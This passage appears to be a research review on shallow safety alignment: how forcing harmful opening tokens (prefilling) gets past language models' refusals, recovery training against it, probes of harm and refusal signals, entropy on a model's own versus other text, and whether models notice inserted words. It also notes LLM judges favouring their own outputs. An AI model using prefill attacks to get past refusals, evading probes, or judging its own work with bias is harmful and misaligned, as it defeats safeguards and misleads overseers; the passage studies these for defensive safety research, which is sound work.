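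The theorem doesn't prove that safety training leaves later positions unchanged. A network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at the first token can also affect its output at the hundredth. Young's account of where training converges rules this out by assumption, because it treats each position as if it had its own parameters. Harm also tends to build up as an answer adds detail, so the opening rarely determines how harmful the whole answer is.

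DPO needs a different explanation, because its rejected responses can include full harmful answers, which train the model on late positions too. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the training signal at these positions is weak, because language models become more confident about a text as it goes on. If the model gives probability p to the next token of a training text, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. A surprising first token with p = 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, and a predictable later one with p = 0.95 gets 0.05. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of this assumption, both supervised training and DPO change late positions very little.

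Their measurements support only a weaker version of the claim. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base models' confidence in the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. That leaves a training signal of about one half at each of several hundred tokens, which is not negligible. For supervised training, the missing examples are therefore probably the more important cause, since any late signal comes from the later words of refusals and teaches the model how to finish one. For DPO, the weak signal matters more, and the data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in their early tokens.

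### Training a model to turn back

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer a, and a refusal r that follows abruptly. The result isn't coherent prose, which is why neither human writers nor the model would ordinarily produce it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

α × E[−log p(r | x, a₁, …, aₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

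The first term rewards a refusal after k harmful tokens. Half the time k was 0, which is normal refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it, so this term keeps the model useful. The training used 256 harmful examples and an α of 0.2.

| Harmful tokens forced | Harmful responses, original model | Harmful responses, after recovery training |
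|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

As intended, the training increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions of harmful answers, and it reduced answer quality only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older model, a judge preferred 49.5% of the trained model's answers, down from 51.8% before the training. The training also helped against attacks that force no text. Under one of them, the rate of harmful answers on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

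Young's analysis gives a reason why such training works and why its effect might fade later in a response. Adding a penalty for failing to return to refusing raises the log-odds of a recovery token (one that begins that return) by a fixed amount. If the base model would produce a recovery token with a probability of 1%, raising the log-odds by 5 increases that to 60%. If the penalty shrinks by 5% with each token, the log-odds rise by only 0.4 at the 50th token, and the probability rises only to 1.5%.

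Later tests found that the protection weakens deeper into a response but doesn't vanish. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), a Gemma model with this kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the same model without it refused at most 1.3%. Just 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut the trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from about 90% to 10%.

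Lyu and colleagues tested whether recovery training still works when the harmful text appears in a position the training didn't cover. Without the training, 77% to 86% of responses were harmful, depending on how much text they forced. With it, 18% to 34% were harmful. They describe this as poor transfer because the same model did better at the position it was trained on, where 4% to 21% of responses were harmful. Still, the drop from about 80% to about 25% means that the model learned something more general than how to respond at one position.

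### Later tests on other models

Further tests support the basic finding. Struppek and colleagues found the weakness in all 50 open-weight models they tested. For most of the large recent ones, at least one of 115 forced openings worked on nearly every request, and for the most resistant, at least one worked on 75% of requests. Zhang and colleagues report that 25 forced tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% on several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model with deeper protection, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that refused later or in different words would have looked less safe than it was.

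*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen et al., 2026) compares the effect of placing the same text at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the response, in 32 open models. The text raised the share of unsafe responses by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points in the prompt and by 34.6 to 41.4 points in the response. In both cases it comes near the end of what the network reads. The main difference is whether it comes before or after the markers that open the assistant's turn. When it comes before them, the model still writes the first word of the response, where safety training is strongest. Shallow safety training would therefore produce a larger effect when the text is in the response, as observed here.

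The question is harder for reasoning models, because their first words belong to a reasoning trace. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each trace. In all four models they tested, answers varied much less once the trace was fixed, so something in the trace often determined whether the model refused. For prompts where a model's own traces led to different outcomes, they then resampled from successive points in each trace. In a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually, so its refusals are not well described as happening in the first few tokens.

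Diffusion language models show a different pattern. They start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, and each prediction can use text on both sides. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on 100 harmful questions. After a forced opening, the model often wrote a short response that turned back into a refusal. Forced text in the middle weakened safety more, and the effect grew with distance from the start. This makes sense because the model has to write an earlier part that fits the later text. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) adds that in such models the activations at response positions carry safety information even while every position is still blank, and that this complements the information in the prompt's activations. The concentration of safety training on opening words may therefore depend on writing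 from left to right.

### Signals of harm and refusal later in a response

A model that carries on with a harmful answer might still represent the answer as harmful. One way to check is to subtract a model's average activations over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones, which gives a direction in activation space. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method to find the refusal direction, whose removal largely stops a model from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a separate direction for harmfulness. Pushing activations along it could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of harm.

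A network could detect that a request is harmful and still comply. How closely refusal is linked to detecting harm varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal appeared to depend on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

Activations at the end of the prompt don't always show harm that becomes plain later. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes of these activations caught most plainly worded harmful requests but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests in disguise. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to three kinds of disguised request that had succeeded in getting harmful answers, so the model had written the text itself. At the prompt, the signal for harm, refusal or both was weak. In the response, both signals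 were strong for two of the kinds and weaker for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal arrives too late to redirect an answer already under way.

The researchers measured the signal in each kind of response at the token where it peaked, which shows that the signal occurred but not that it lasted. The separation between harm and refusal also appeared only in late layers. They then trained the model to make the two signals rise together, and the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell by a factor of 4.7. That training also included ordinary refusal examples, so the improvement doesn't prove that the attacks had worked because the signals weren't linked.

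Zhang and colleagues studied much longer harmful text written by another model. At various depths in the text, they made a temporary copy of the conversation, added to it the markers that open an assistant's turn, and read the activations at those markers. A linear probe on these activations separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy and still worked after 2,500 forced tokens. Probes on the last token of the response itself did consistently worse. This need not conflict with Chua and colleagues' findings. They built their directions from averages over 32 response tokens, while the activations at a single token may mostly concern that token and the next one.

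The same markers also restored refusals. When Zhang and colleagues inserted them after 500 harmful tokens, the Gemma model refused 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 1.3% or less when it continued without them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to above 95%.

The harm can be detected from the text alone. An independent classifier from IBM, with no access to the model's activations, flagged between 95.6% and 99.6% of the same responses. Any network that reads well will probably contain the information that such text is harmful, however it tends to respond, so the probe's results do not establish that the model knew all along that it was doing something wrong. In distilled DeepSeek models, the probe remained near 100% while the restored refusals were much less reliable. The inserted markers that restored refusals put the model back at the start of a turn, where its training was strongest.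 They show that it refuses from there, but not that it was about to refuse in mid-answer.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) proposes that models have a latent awareness of safety as they write, but that their tendency to keep the text coherent often overrides it. However, its detector runs the text through a copy of the model that has had extra safety training, so part of the signal may come from that training.

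*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a model can lose a refusal partway through. Yin and colleagues used a probe to track a "refusal score" through models' own reasoning traces. In several poorly protected models, the score stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-protected models showed little or no drop. The probe may have learned to detect harmful topics instead of refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples from harmless ones. But Yin and colleagues also switched off a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions, chosen because they lowered the score. Harmful responses then fell below 10%, so in these models something did suppress a refusal that would otherwise have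 appeared.

### Two readings of a harmful continuation

Suppose that a model refuses a request every time, but gives a full harmful answer after a forced opening. One reading is that the forced words got past a habit of refusing and exposed what the model is like underneath. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) states a version of this, in which safety training leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place and only makes it less likely to appear. The other reading is that the network is completing a text in a state it almost never enters, so the result reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. The two lead to different predictions:

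| Test | If forcing exposes the underlying model | If forcing produces text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Force a refusal on a base model that usually complies | It abandons the refusal and complies | It continues the refusal |
| Force a refusal of a harmless request on a helpful model | It abandons the refusal and helps | It continues the refusal |
| Compare forced compliant openings with the model's own rare ones | Harm follows about equally often | The rates can differ widely |
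| Compare models with each other | Models that do more harm after forcing also do more harm unforced, once something else weakens the habit | Rates after forcing mainly reflect the text and any recovery training |

In the refusal-prefix test, Llama's base model complied with most harmful requests when no opening was forced, but gave harmful answers to only 2.1% when its response was made to start with the most effective refusal opening. That low rate doesn't show that the base model is harmless by disposition, and a harmful answer after a forced opening likewise doesn't prove that a chat model is harmful by disposition. The cases aren't perfectly symmetrical, because a detailed harmful answer requires knowledge that continuing a refusal doesn't, and forced text is good evidence of that knowledge.

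The result is more mixed on harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) includes a baseline that forces a refusal at the start of every response. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusals from 10% to 29% on one set of harmless requests and from 11% to 24% on another. The forced words had an effect, but the model still went on to help most of the time. Pure text completion would have produced far more refusals. It seems that training can return a model to its usual behavior when it covers the whole length of a response, as helpfulness training does.

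That suggests the forced opening may simply have applied the model's ordinary helpfulness to the wrong request. Models are trained extensively to answer questions fully, and a model that has begun a harmful answer is already answering one. Two other findings also fit badly with the idea that the model is willing to do harm beneath its habit of refusing. Chua and colleagues found refusal signals in complying responses, and some models disown a harmful prefill when asked about it.

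Comparisons between models mostly favour the second reading so far, though they don't settle it. In the most extreme case Li and colleagues report, a forced opening raised Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct's rate of unsafe responses from 0.6% to 96.5%. Zhang and colleagues found several models that all refused nearly every direct request and all stopped refusing after 25 forced tokens. Recovery training can lower the forced rate from 57% to under 5% in a model that already refused nearly all direct requests. The forced rate can therefore change greatly while the unforced rate hardly moves, as in the example of models A and B. But the first reading makes predictions about how a model behaves when refusal fails for some other reason, and these results don't show how the same models behave then.

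The third test is the most informative, and the closest anyone has come to running it is with reasoning models. For one harmful request, Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's own reasoning traces and prefilled each one 15 times. Two sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. How the model continues after each sentence is some evidence of its disposition here, because it also writes both sentences without prefilling. But Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the model already sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

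For a request that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, the equivalent test would need many of the rare responses in which the model doesn't refuse. A researcher would cut each one off after its first few words, let the model continue, and compare the continuations with those that follow forced openings of the same length and content. This would test the assumption, made in the example of models A and B, that forced openings are a fair substitute for the model's own.

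## How a model's internal state differs on its own text and on other text

A forced opening is a fair substitute for one the model wrote only if the network responds to both in much the same way. It does when the forced text is an exact copy in an unchanged context, but most forced text isn't an exact copy. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that large chat models' next-token predictions are less certain when the preceding text came from another model than when it was their own, even if the other model's text answers the same question in a similar style.

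### Entropy on a model's own answers and on other models' answers

Their main experiment used five chat models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?" and "How do airplanes stay in the sky?" Each model then processed all five sets of answers by teacher forcing, and the researchers averaged its entropy over the tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

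The design rules out the explanation that Llama's prose is just easier to predict, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. If authorship made no difference and the five models behaved independently, the chance of each having its lowest entropy on its own answers would be at most 1 in 3,125.

The researchers also had Llama-3.1-70B process the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without chat markers. Its own answers gave the lowest entropy in all three cases, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts. But the chat version had written Llama's answers, so this comparison doesn't show how a base model processes its own output.

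The gap grows with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The comparison texts always came from the same five large models, so the smallest models' own answers were probably weaker than the comparison texts. That difference in quality may have hidden part of the gap for those models.

### The headline figure and the controlled gap

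The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy across model families and sizes. The comparison between authors can't support this, because the smallest models show no gap there. The closest match in the body of the paper comes from simulated conversations in which a small Qwen model played the user and each of five chat models played the assistant. Entropy was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. But the two sets of turns differed in role and kind of text as well as author. Chat training mostly teaches a model to predict the assistant's turns, so its entropy would probably be lower there whoever wrote them.

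| Texts compared | What differs besides the author | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own chat responses and web pages | Chat markers, genre and topic | Median entropy of 0.02 and 1.74 nats |
| Assistant's turns and user's turns | Turn and kind of text | Probably the source of "three to four times" |
| Own and other models' answers to the same questions | Wording and quality | Gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters |

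Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely next tokens. In the first row, that number is about 1.02 for chat responses and 5.7 for web pages. A gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats multiplies the number by only 1.1 to 1.5. This smaller effect is the relevant one when a researcher puts another model's answer in the assistant's turn. Text that differs more from a normal reply, such as a crude confession typed by hand, could have a larger effect.

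### When the gap appears in training

OLMo-3 is an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version process its own responses and those of the five large models. The last stage in the table, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for answers that software can check, such as solutions to math problems.

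| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, user's turn or no chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other text | About the same as on other text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

The gap therefore appears before the model has had any reinforcement learning on its own samples. Asvin G. and Lindsey classify both supervised fine-tuning and DPO as off-policy methods, and find it surprising that they are enough to produce the gap. They suggest that chat training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its responses contain few surprising tokens, which makes it more confident about later tokens.

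Research on the diversity of models' output is consistent with the first step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of next tokens while the earlier OLMo-2 models wrote stories. Supervised fine-tuning cut this number by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14.9% in the 13-billion-parameter model. DPO cut it by 20.5% and 25.6%, respectively. Both stages therefore made the models more certain as they wrote, but the study didn't compare the models' own text with other text.

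One weakness of the OLMo-3 comparison is that both the network and its "own" text change from one checkpoint to the next. A base model that rambles when asked a question could have high entropy on its own answer just because the answer rambles. A better test would run every checkpoint on every other checkpoint's responses.

### How one surprising token changes the next prediction

The proposed cascade depends on a link between the surprisal of the text so far and the entropy of what comes next. The researchers measured that link with the single-token test described earlier, in which H is the entropy before the appended token, S is that token's surprisal and H′ is the entropy afterwards. In one example the appended token was "were", the model's top choice, and in others it was "lived" or "built". Writing ΔH for H′ − H, they found an approximately linear relation:

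ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when a token is as surprising as the model expected on average. The sensitivity a was similar for the chat model with chat formatting, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The offset β was strongly negative with chat formatting and near zero in the other two cases.

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.2, that β is −0.3 with chat formatting and 0 without it, and that the entropy before the token is 1.5 nats. If the researcher appends a token with a probability of 1%, its surprisal is 4.61 nats and its relative excess surprise is (4.61 − 1.5)/1.5 = 2.07. With chat formatting, the relative change in entropy is 0.2 × 2.07 − 0.3 = 0.11, so the entropy rises to 1.67 nats. If the token instead has a probability of 50%, the entropy falls to 0.89 nats.

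| Appended token | Surprisal | New entropy with chat formatting | New entropy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 50% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| As surprising as expected | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Probability of 1% | 4.61 | 1.67 | 2.12 |

With these values, a token in the chat case raises the entropy only if its probability is below about 2.4%. Multiplying the relation by H gives H′ ≈ H + *a*(S − H) + βH, so each nat of excess surprisal adds *a* nats of entropy. Llama's median entropy on its own chat responses is 0.02 nats. If the relation held there, forcing a token with a probability of 0.1% would raise the entropy to about 1.4 nats. But the researchers drew their tokens from the model's own distribution, so the fit is weak evidence about tokens that the model would almost never produce.

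β is also unlikely to stay at −0.3 throughout a response. Surprisal averages H on text that the model samples, so the average relative change in entropy there is β. At −0.3 per token, under 3% of the starting entropy would remain after ten tokens, and real responses don't become that predictable. The chat measurements all came from the end of the prompt, just before the first word of the response. That word often settles a lot about what follows, so part of the drop may be due to the position and not to chat formatting in general.

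The link between surprise and entropy also appears over longer texts. Temperature is a sampling setting that favours likely tokens when it is low and gives unlikely ones more chance when it is high. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the base Llama model's entropy stayed roughly flat as it wrote. It fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. Yang and colleagues found a decline in base models even at temperature 1, probably because their sampler kept only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability. Their texts therefore contained fewer surprises than the full distribution would have produced.

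They also replaced the start of a text with random tokens. In both base and chat models, entropy jumped and then fell as the model continued the text. Chat training therefore doesn't create the tendency to react to strange text with uncertainty.

To look for the mechanism, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted the activations at one layer by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged them within bins. Pushing the model's activations towards the high-surprisal averages raised its output entropy, and pushing them towards the low-surprisal averages lowered it. This is evidence that the model uses an internal estimate of surprisal when setting its confidence.

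The same method found activation patterns that track entropy, but pushing the activations along these patterns had almost no effect on the output entropy. When the target values spanned 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. So a probe could detect entropy from activations that do little to control it. The two tests weren't perfectly matched, since the surprise test changed the first 40 layers at half strength and the entropy test changed 17 layers at three times that strength.

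### Prefills that go against the model's plan

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested prefills that the model had written itself. They made eight pairs of prompts, on topics from sport to philosophers. Each pair had an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. In 50 responses to each open prompt, chat Llama repeated the same few topics far more than the base model did. The prompt had largely settled the topic before the model wrote anything, and the researchers interpret this as a plan.

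They then took the first words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, here "Haggis is", and prefilled them after each prompt. They generated ten continuations in each condition and averaged the model's entropy from the 6th to the 300th token. In all eight domains, the chat model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it is almost certainly a slip, because the graph's caption, the abstract and the discussion all give the direction reported here. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

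If open prompts simply permitted more varied answers whatever the prefill, the base model's entropy should have risen as well. It is harder to tell whether the chat model's reaction involves a plan, because "Haggis" is an unlikely first word after the open prompt, and that alone could produce the same result. The model can also report such prefills when asked. It apparently does so through a separate mechanism, since overwriting its stored activations for the user's prompt changed its answer.

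An average over nearly 300 tokens doesn't show how long the effect lasts. A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), gives some evidence on this. Llama-3.1-70B was told to play a pirate captain, a noir detective or a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in that role. G. then replayed each answer under the original instruction and under a generic one, "You are a helpful assistant". The generic replay is the same shortcut as collecting lies under an instruction and replaying them without it. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high under the generic instruction as under the original. The ratio was smaller by the 80th token.

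G. plotted running averages, which carry early surprises forward, so the surprisal of individual tokens may have converged sooner than it appears to on the graph. But low surprisal later in the text doesn't mean that the model has returned to its usual state. G. tentatively suggests that the model gradually infers which character is speaking and starts to predict that character's words. If that is right, a model processing a long forced lie could end up with low surprisal because it has started to predict what a liar would say.

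In the replay, the first token had a surprisal of 15 to 22 nats even under the original instruction. G. attributes this to the openness of a first word, but a difference in formatting between the original run and the replay is more likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token distribution can't exceed 11.8 nats, and it would hardly ever sample a token with a surprisal of 15 nats or more. Checking the surprisal of the first few tokens is an easy way to catch such an error.

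### Familiar wording or authorship

A model almost by definition assigns high probability to its own text, so its lower entropy there could come from familiar wording, with no separate judgement about who wrote it. Yang and colleagues propose a version of this explanation, in which chat training steers a model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure" that lead into predictable continuations already present in the base model. When a small chat model supplied a word wherever the base Llama-3-70B's prediction was uncertain, the base model's later output became more predictable. This may well explain why chat-style text generally has low entropy, but not why each of five chat models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, unless each also has its own characteristic phrasing.

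A similar dispute concerns models that judge answers and sometimes rate their own too highly. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of six models, whether an answer was their own made little difference at a given perplexity. The researchers had no perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest bias.

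Later results suggest that perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. For these outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test (a ratio of 1 means no self-preference). The health result shows almost no bias, and even within that quarter, a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as the familiarity account predicts. But the bias recovered when they removed differences in style more thoroughly.

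A label can also affect how a model responds to a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge a text was its own or another model's changed the score it gave the same text. Forced text may have a similar effect, because the markers around the assistant's turn in effect label it as the model's own. That would fit the finding that the same answers produce lower entropy in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

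A model can also sometimes distinguish predictable text from its own. Llama-3.1-70B has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, but G. found that it almost never identifies them as its own. Its answers about authorship must therefore depend on more than low entropy.

These results do not establish what causes the entropy gap. A direct test would use other models' answers to which the tested model assigns the same likelihood as its own. If the gap disappeared, researchers could choose forced text by its low surprisal, whoever wrote it. If some of the gap remained, matching surprisal would not be enough. Asvin G. and Lindsey think that likelihood and familiarity from training both contribute. They leave open whether the model recognises its own style or compares the text with a stored plan.

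An entropy gap need not change what a model decides. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices by five models, each between a description written by a person and one written by one of the five models. The models strongly preferred machine-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would probably have detected an effect of five points. Most of these models were not in the entropy experiments, and nobody measured their entropy on these descriptions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

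### The same quantity in different directions

The bin averages described earlier trace a curve through activation space as surprise or entropy rises. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared these curves between a base model on web text and a chat model on its own responses. They used two measures. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions match, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores direction and compares shape, with 1 for identical shapes. The main text and Appendix C.3 give different values:

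| Comparison | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on web text and chat model on its own text (main text, all 80 layers) | Near 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The same comparison (Appendix C.3, layer 21) | −0.06 to −0.38 | At least 0.79 for six of eight features, 0.16 and 0.23 for the others |
| Base model and chat model, both on web text (Appendix C.3, layer 21) | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven features, 0.07 for the eighth | Low only for that same feature (0.19) |

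The cosine values may differ because the main text describes all layers and the appendix only one. The CKA values are harder to reconcile, so it's unclear how well the shape of the curves is preserved. Both accounts show that the directions no longer align. The last row shows that chat training changed most of these directions much less when the model processed web text than when it processed its own chat responses.

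Chat formatting could have caused that change. To check, the researchers kept the chat model and format fixed but replaced the model's turns in a conversation with turns from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the model's own turns and for Qwen's turns were still almost perpendicular. A 3-billion-parameter model writes differently from a 70-billion-parameter one, so this control doesn't separate authorship from style or quality. The matched values may also come from different kinds of token. An entropy of 1.5 nats is ordinary on web text but rare in Llama's own responses, where it may occur mainly at points like the start of a new idea.

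The paper didn't test a probe across the two kinds of text, so the possible consequence for probes is an inference. A linear probe measures activations along a fixed direction. If the property it detects lies along a different direction on the model's own text, the signal it picks up is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose a probe fitted on forced text separates two classes by three standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the direction changes but the signal and the noise stay the same size, a cosine of 0.3 reduces the AUROC to 0.74, and a cosine of 0 reduces it to 0.5. A cosine of −0.2 reduces it to 0.34, which means the probe ranks most pairs of cases from the two classes in the wrong order.

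Entropy and surprise are unusual properties, however, because they describe the network's own predictions. Directions for a text's content, such as its topic, might move much less. The risk is greatest if a probe has partly learned to detect surprise by accident, which could happen if the forced lies in the probe's training data were more surprising to the model than the forced truths.

### Control of activations when the words are fixed

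In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a classifier to a model's activations on short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral acts. This gave a content-based "morality" direction at each layer. They then showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations on it along a chosen direction, and told the model to imitate one of the labels.

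In one condition, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers inserted a random sentence from the dataset, so the model could respond to the instruction only through its activations. They measured how well the model controlled its activations with Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, divided by their standard deviation. Models could shift their activations in both conditions, and the morality direction was among the easiest to control. But the effect was much smaller on inserted sentences and close to zero in early layers. It was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models.

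A model that writes its own sentence can produce the required activations through its choice of words. When the text is forced, the words are fixed, and the model can only vary how it processes them. An instruction to lie, for example, might affect activations less when the researcher supplies the sentence than when the model composes the lie. That effect would be hard to detect in early layers, because their activations mostly reflect the words themselves.

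Part of the difference may arise because d divides the shift in the average by the standard deviation. The inserted sentences were a random mix of moral and immoral acts, so their activations probably varied more along the morality direction than those of sentences written to match a label. If the instruction moved the average by one unit in both conditions, d would be 1 for written sentences with a standard deviation of 1, but 0.33 for inserted sentences with a standard deviation of 3. The results still show that the words before a forced sentence affect how the network processes it.

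The free-writing condition also informally tests whether a direction fitted on other text carries over to a model's own text. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the morality direction on sentences from a dataset, and it still clearly separated the sentences that models wrote under the two instructions, so it can't have rotated away completely on the models' own text. But the models were imitating examples from the same dataset, so their sentences may have resembled the ones used to fit the direction. The difference between the two kinds of text would be larger for a probe meant to detect deception in ordinary conversation.

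## Whether models can tell inserted words from their own

A chat model can process its own text differently from other text without being able to report which is which. Whether it can report this matters for research with forced text, because a model that recognises an inserted sentence may respond to it as somebody else's mistake. Researchers usually test this by forcing text and then asking the model, in the next turn, whether it meant to say that. Models often answer that they did not. This answer may mean that the model detected the insertion, but a model could also disown a sentence just because it is harmful or wrong.

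### Recomputing a reply or consulting a plan

The network has no record of which tokens it sampled, so it can judge whether it wrote a text only by comparing the text with what it would have written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes two ways it could do this. It could recompute the likely reply from the words of the prompt, or it could use the plan it had already formed. While a network processes a prompt, it computes predictions about the reply and caches intermediate results for every token, which it can use at later tokens through attention. Lindsey treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum, since the cached results range from ones close to the raw words to ones close to a finished prediction.

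In ordinary use, both methods give the same answer. If a researcher forces the reply "bread" after a sentence about a ticking clock, "bread" is unlikely under both a fresh calculation and the original plan. To tell the two methods apart, an experimenter has to change the stored results without changing the words.

### Planting a plan before a forced word

Lindsey tested whether a range of Anthropic's Claude models could tell inserted words from their own. He showed each model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word as the model's reply and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

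Lindsey then added a trace of the forced word to the stored results. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before its reply to a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He repeated the conversation and added this pattern to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented reasons why the word had come to mind. In one case it began to explain "bread", then backed away from the explanation because it was so strange. Lindsey still counted that reply as an acceptance.

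He ran the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs. As a control, he injected the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that any change depended on a match with the forced word. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. When he injected the matching pattern after the forced word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, he found no similar effect. To make the model accept "bread", the pattern therefore has to be in place before the word appears, and a general push towards the word is not enough.

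The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting about two thirds of the way through had worked best in Lindsey's other experiments on Opus 4.1 but was not effective here. He concludes that models use several separate mechanisms to report on their internal states. He suggests that in this experiment, attention heads compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction.

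Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest drop in apologies, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The smaller drops are less certain because Lindsey reports each model's best result over all the layers and injection strengths he tried. With 50 trials, an apology rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the best of 50 independent settings will beat the average by about two standard errors through luck alone. A model could therefore show a drop of several points even if the injection had no real effect on its apologies.

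The words never changed, so the experiment rules out an explanation based only on rereading them. It is less clear that the model consulted a plan. The injected pattern may have made the sentence seem to be partly about bread, and a model that recomputed its reply from this altered reading would also accept the word. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the wording survived the injection.

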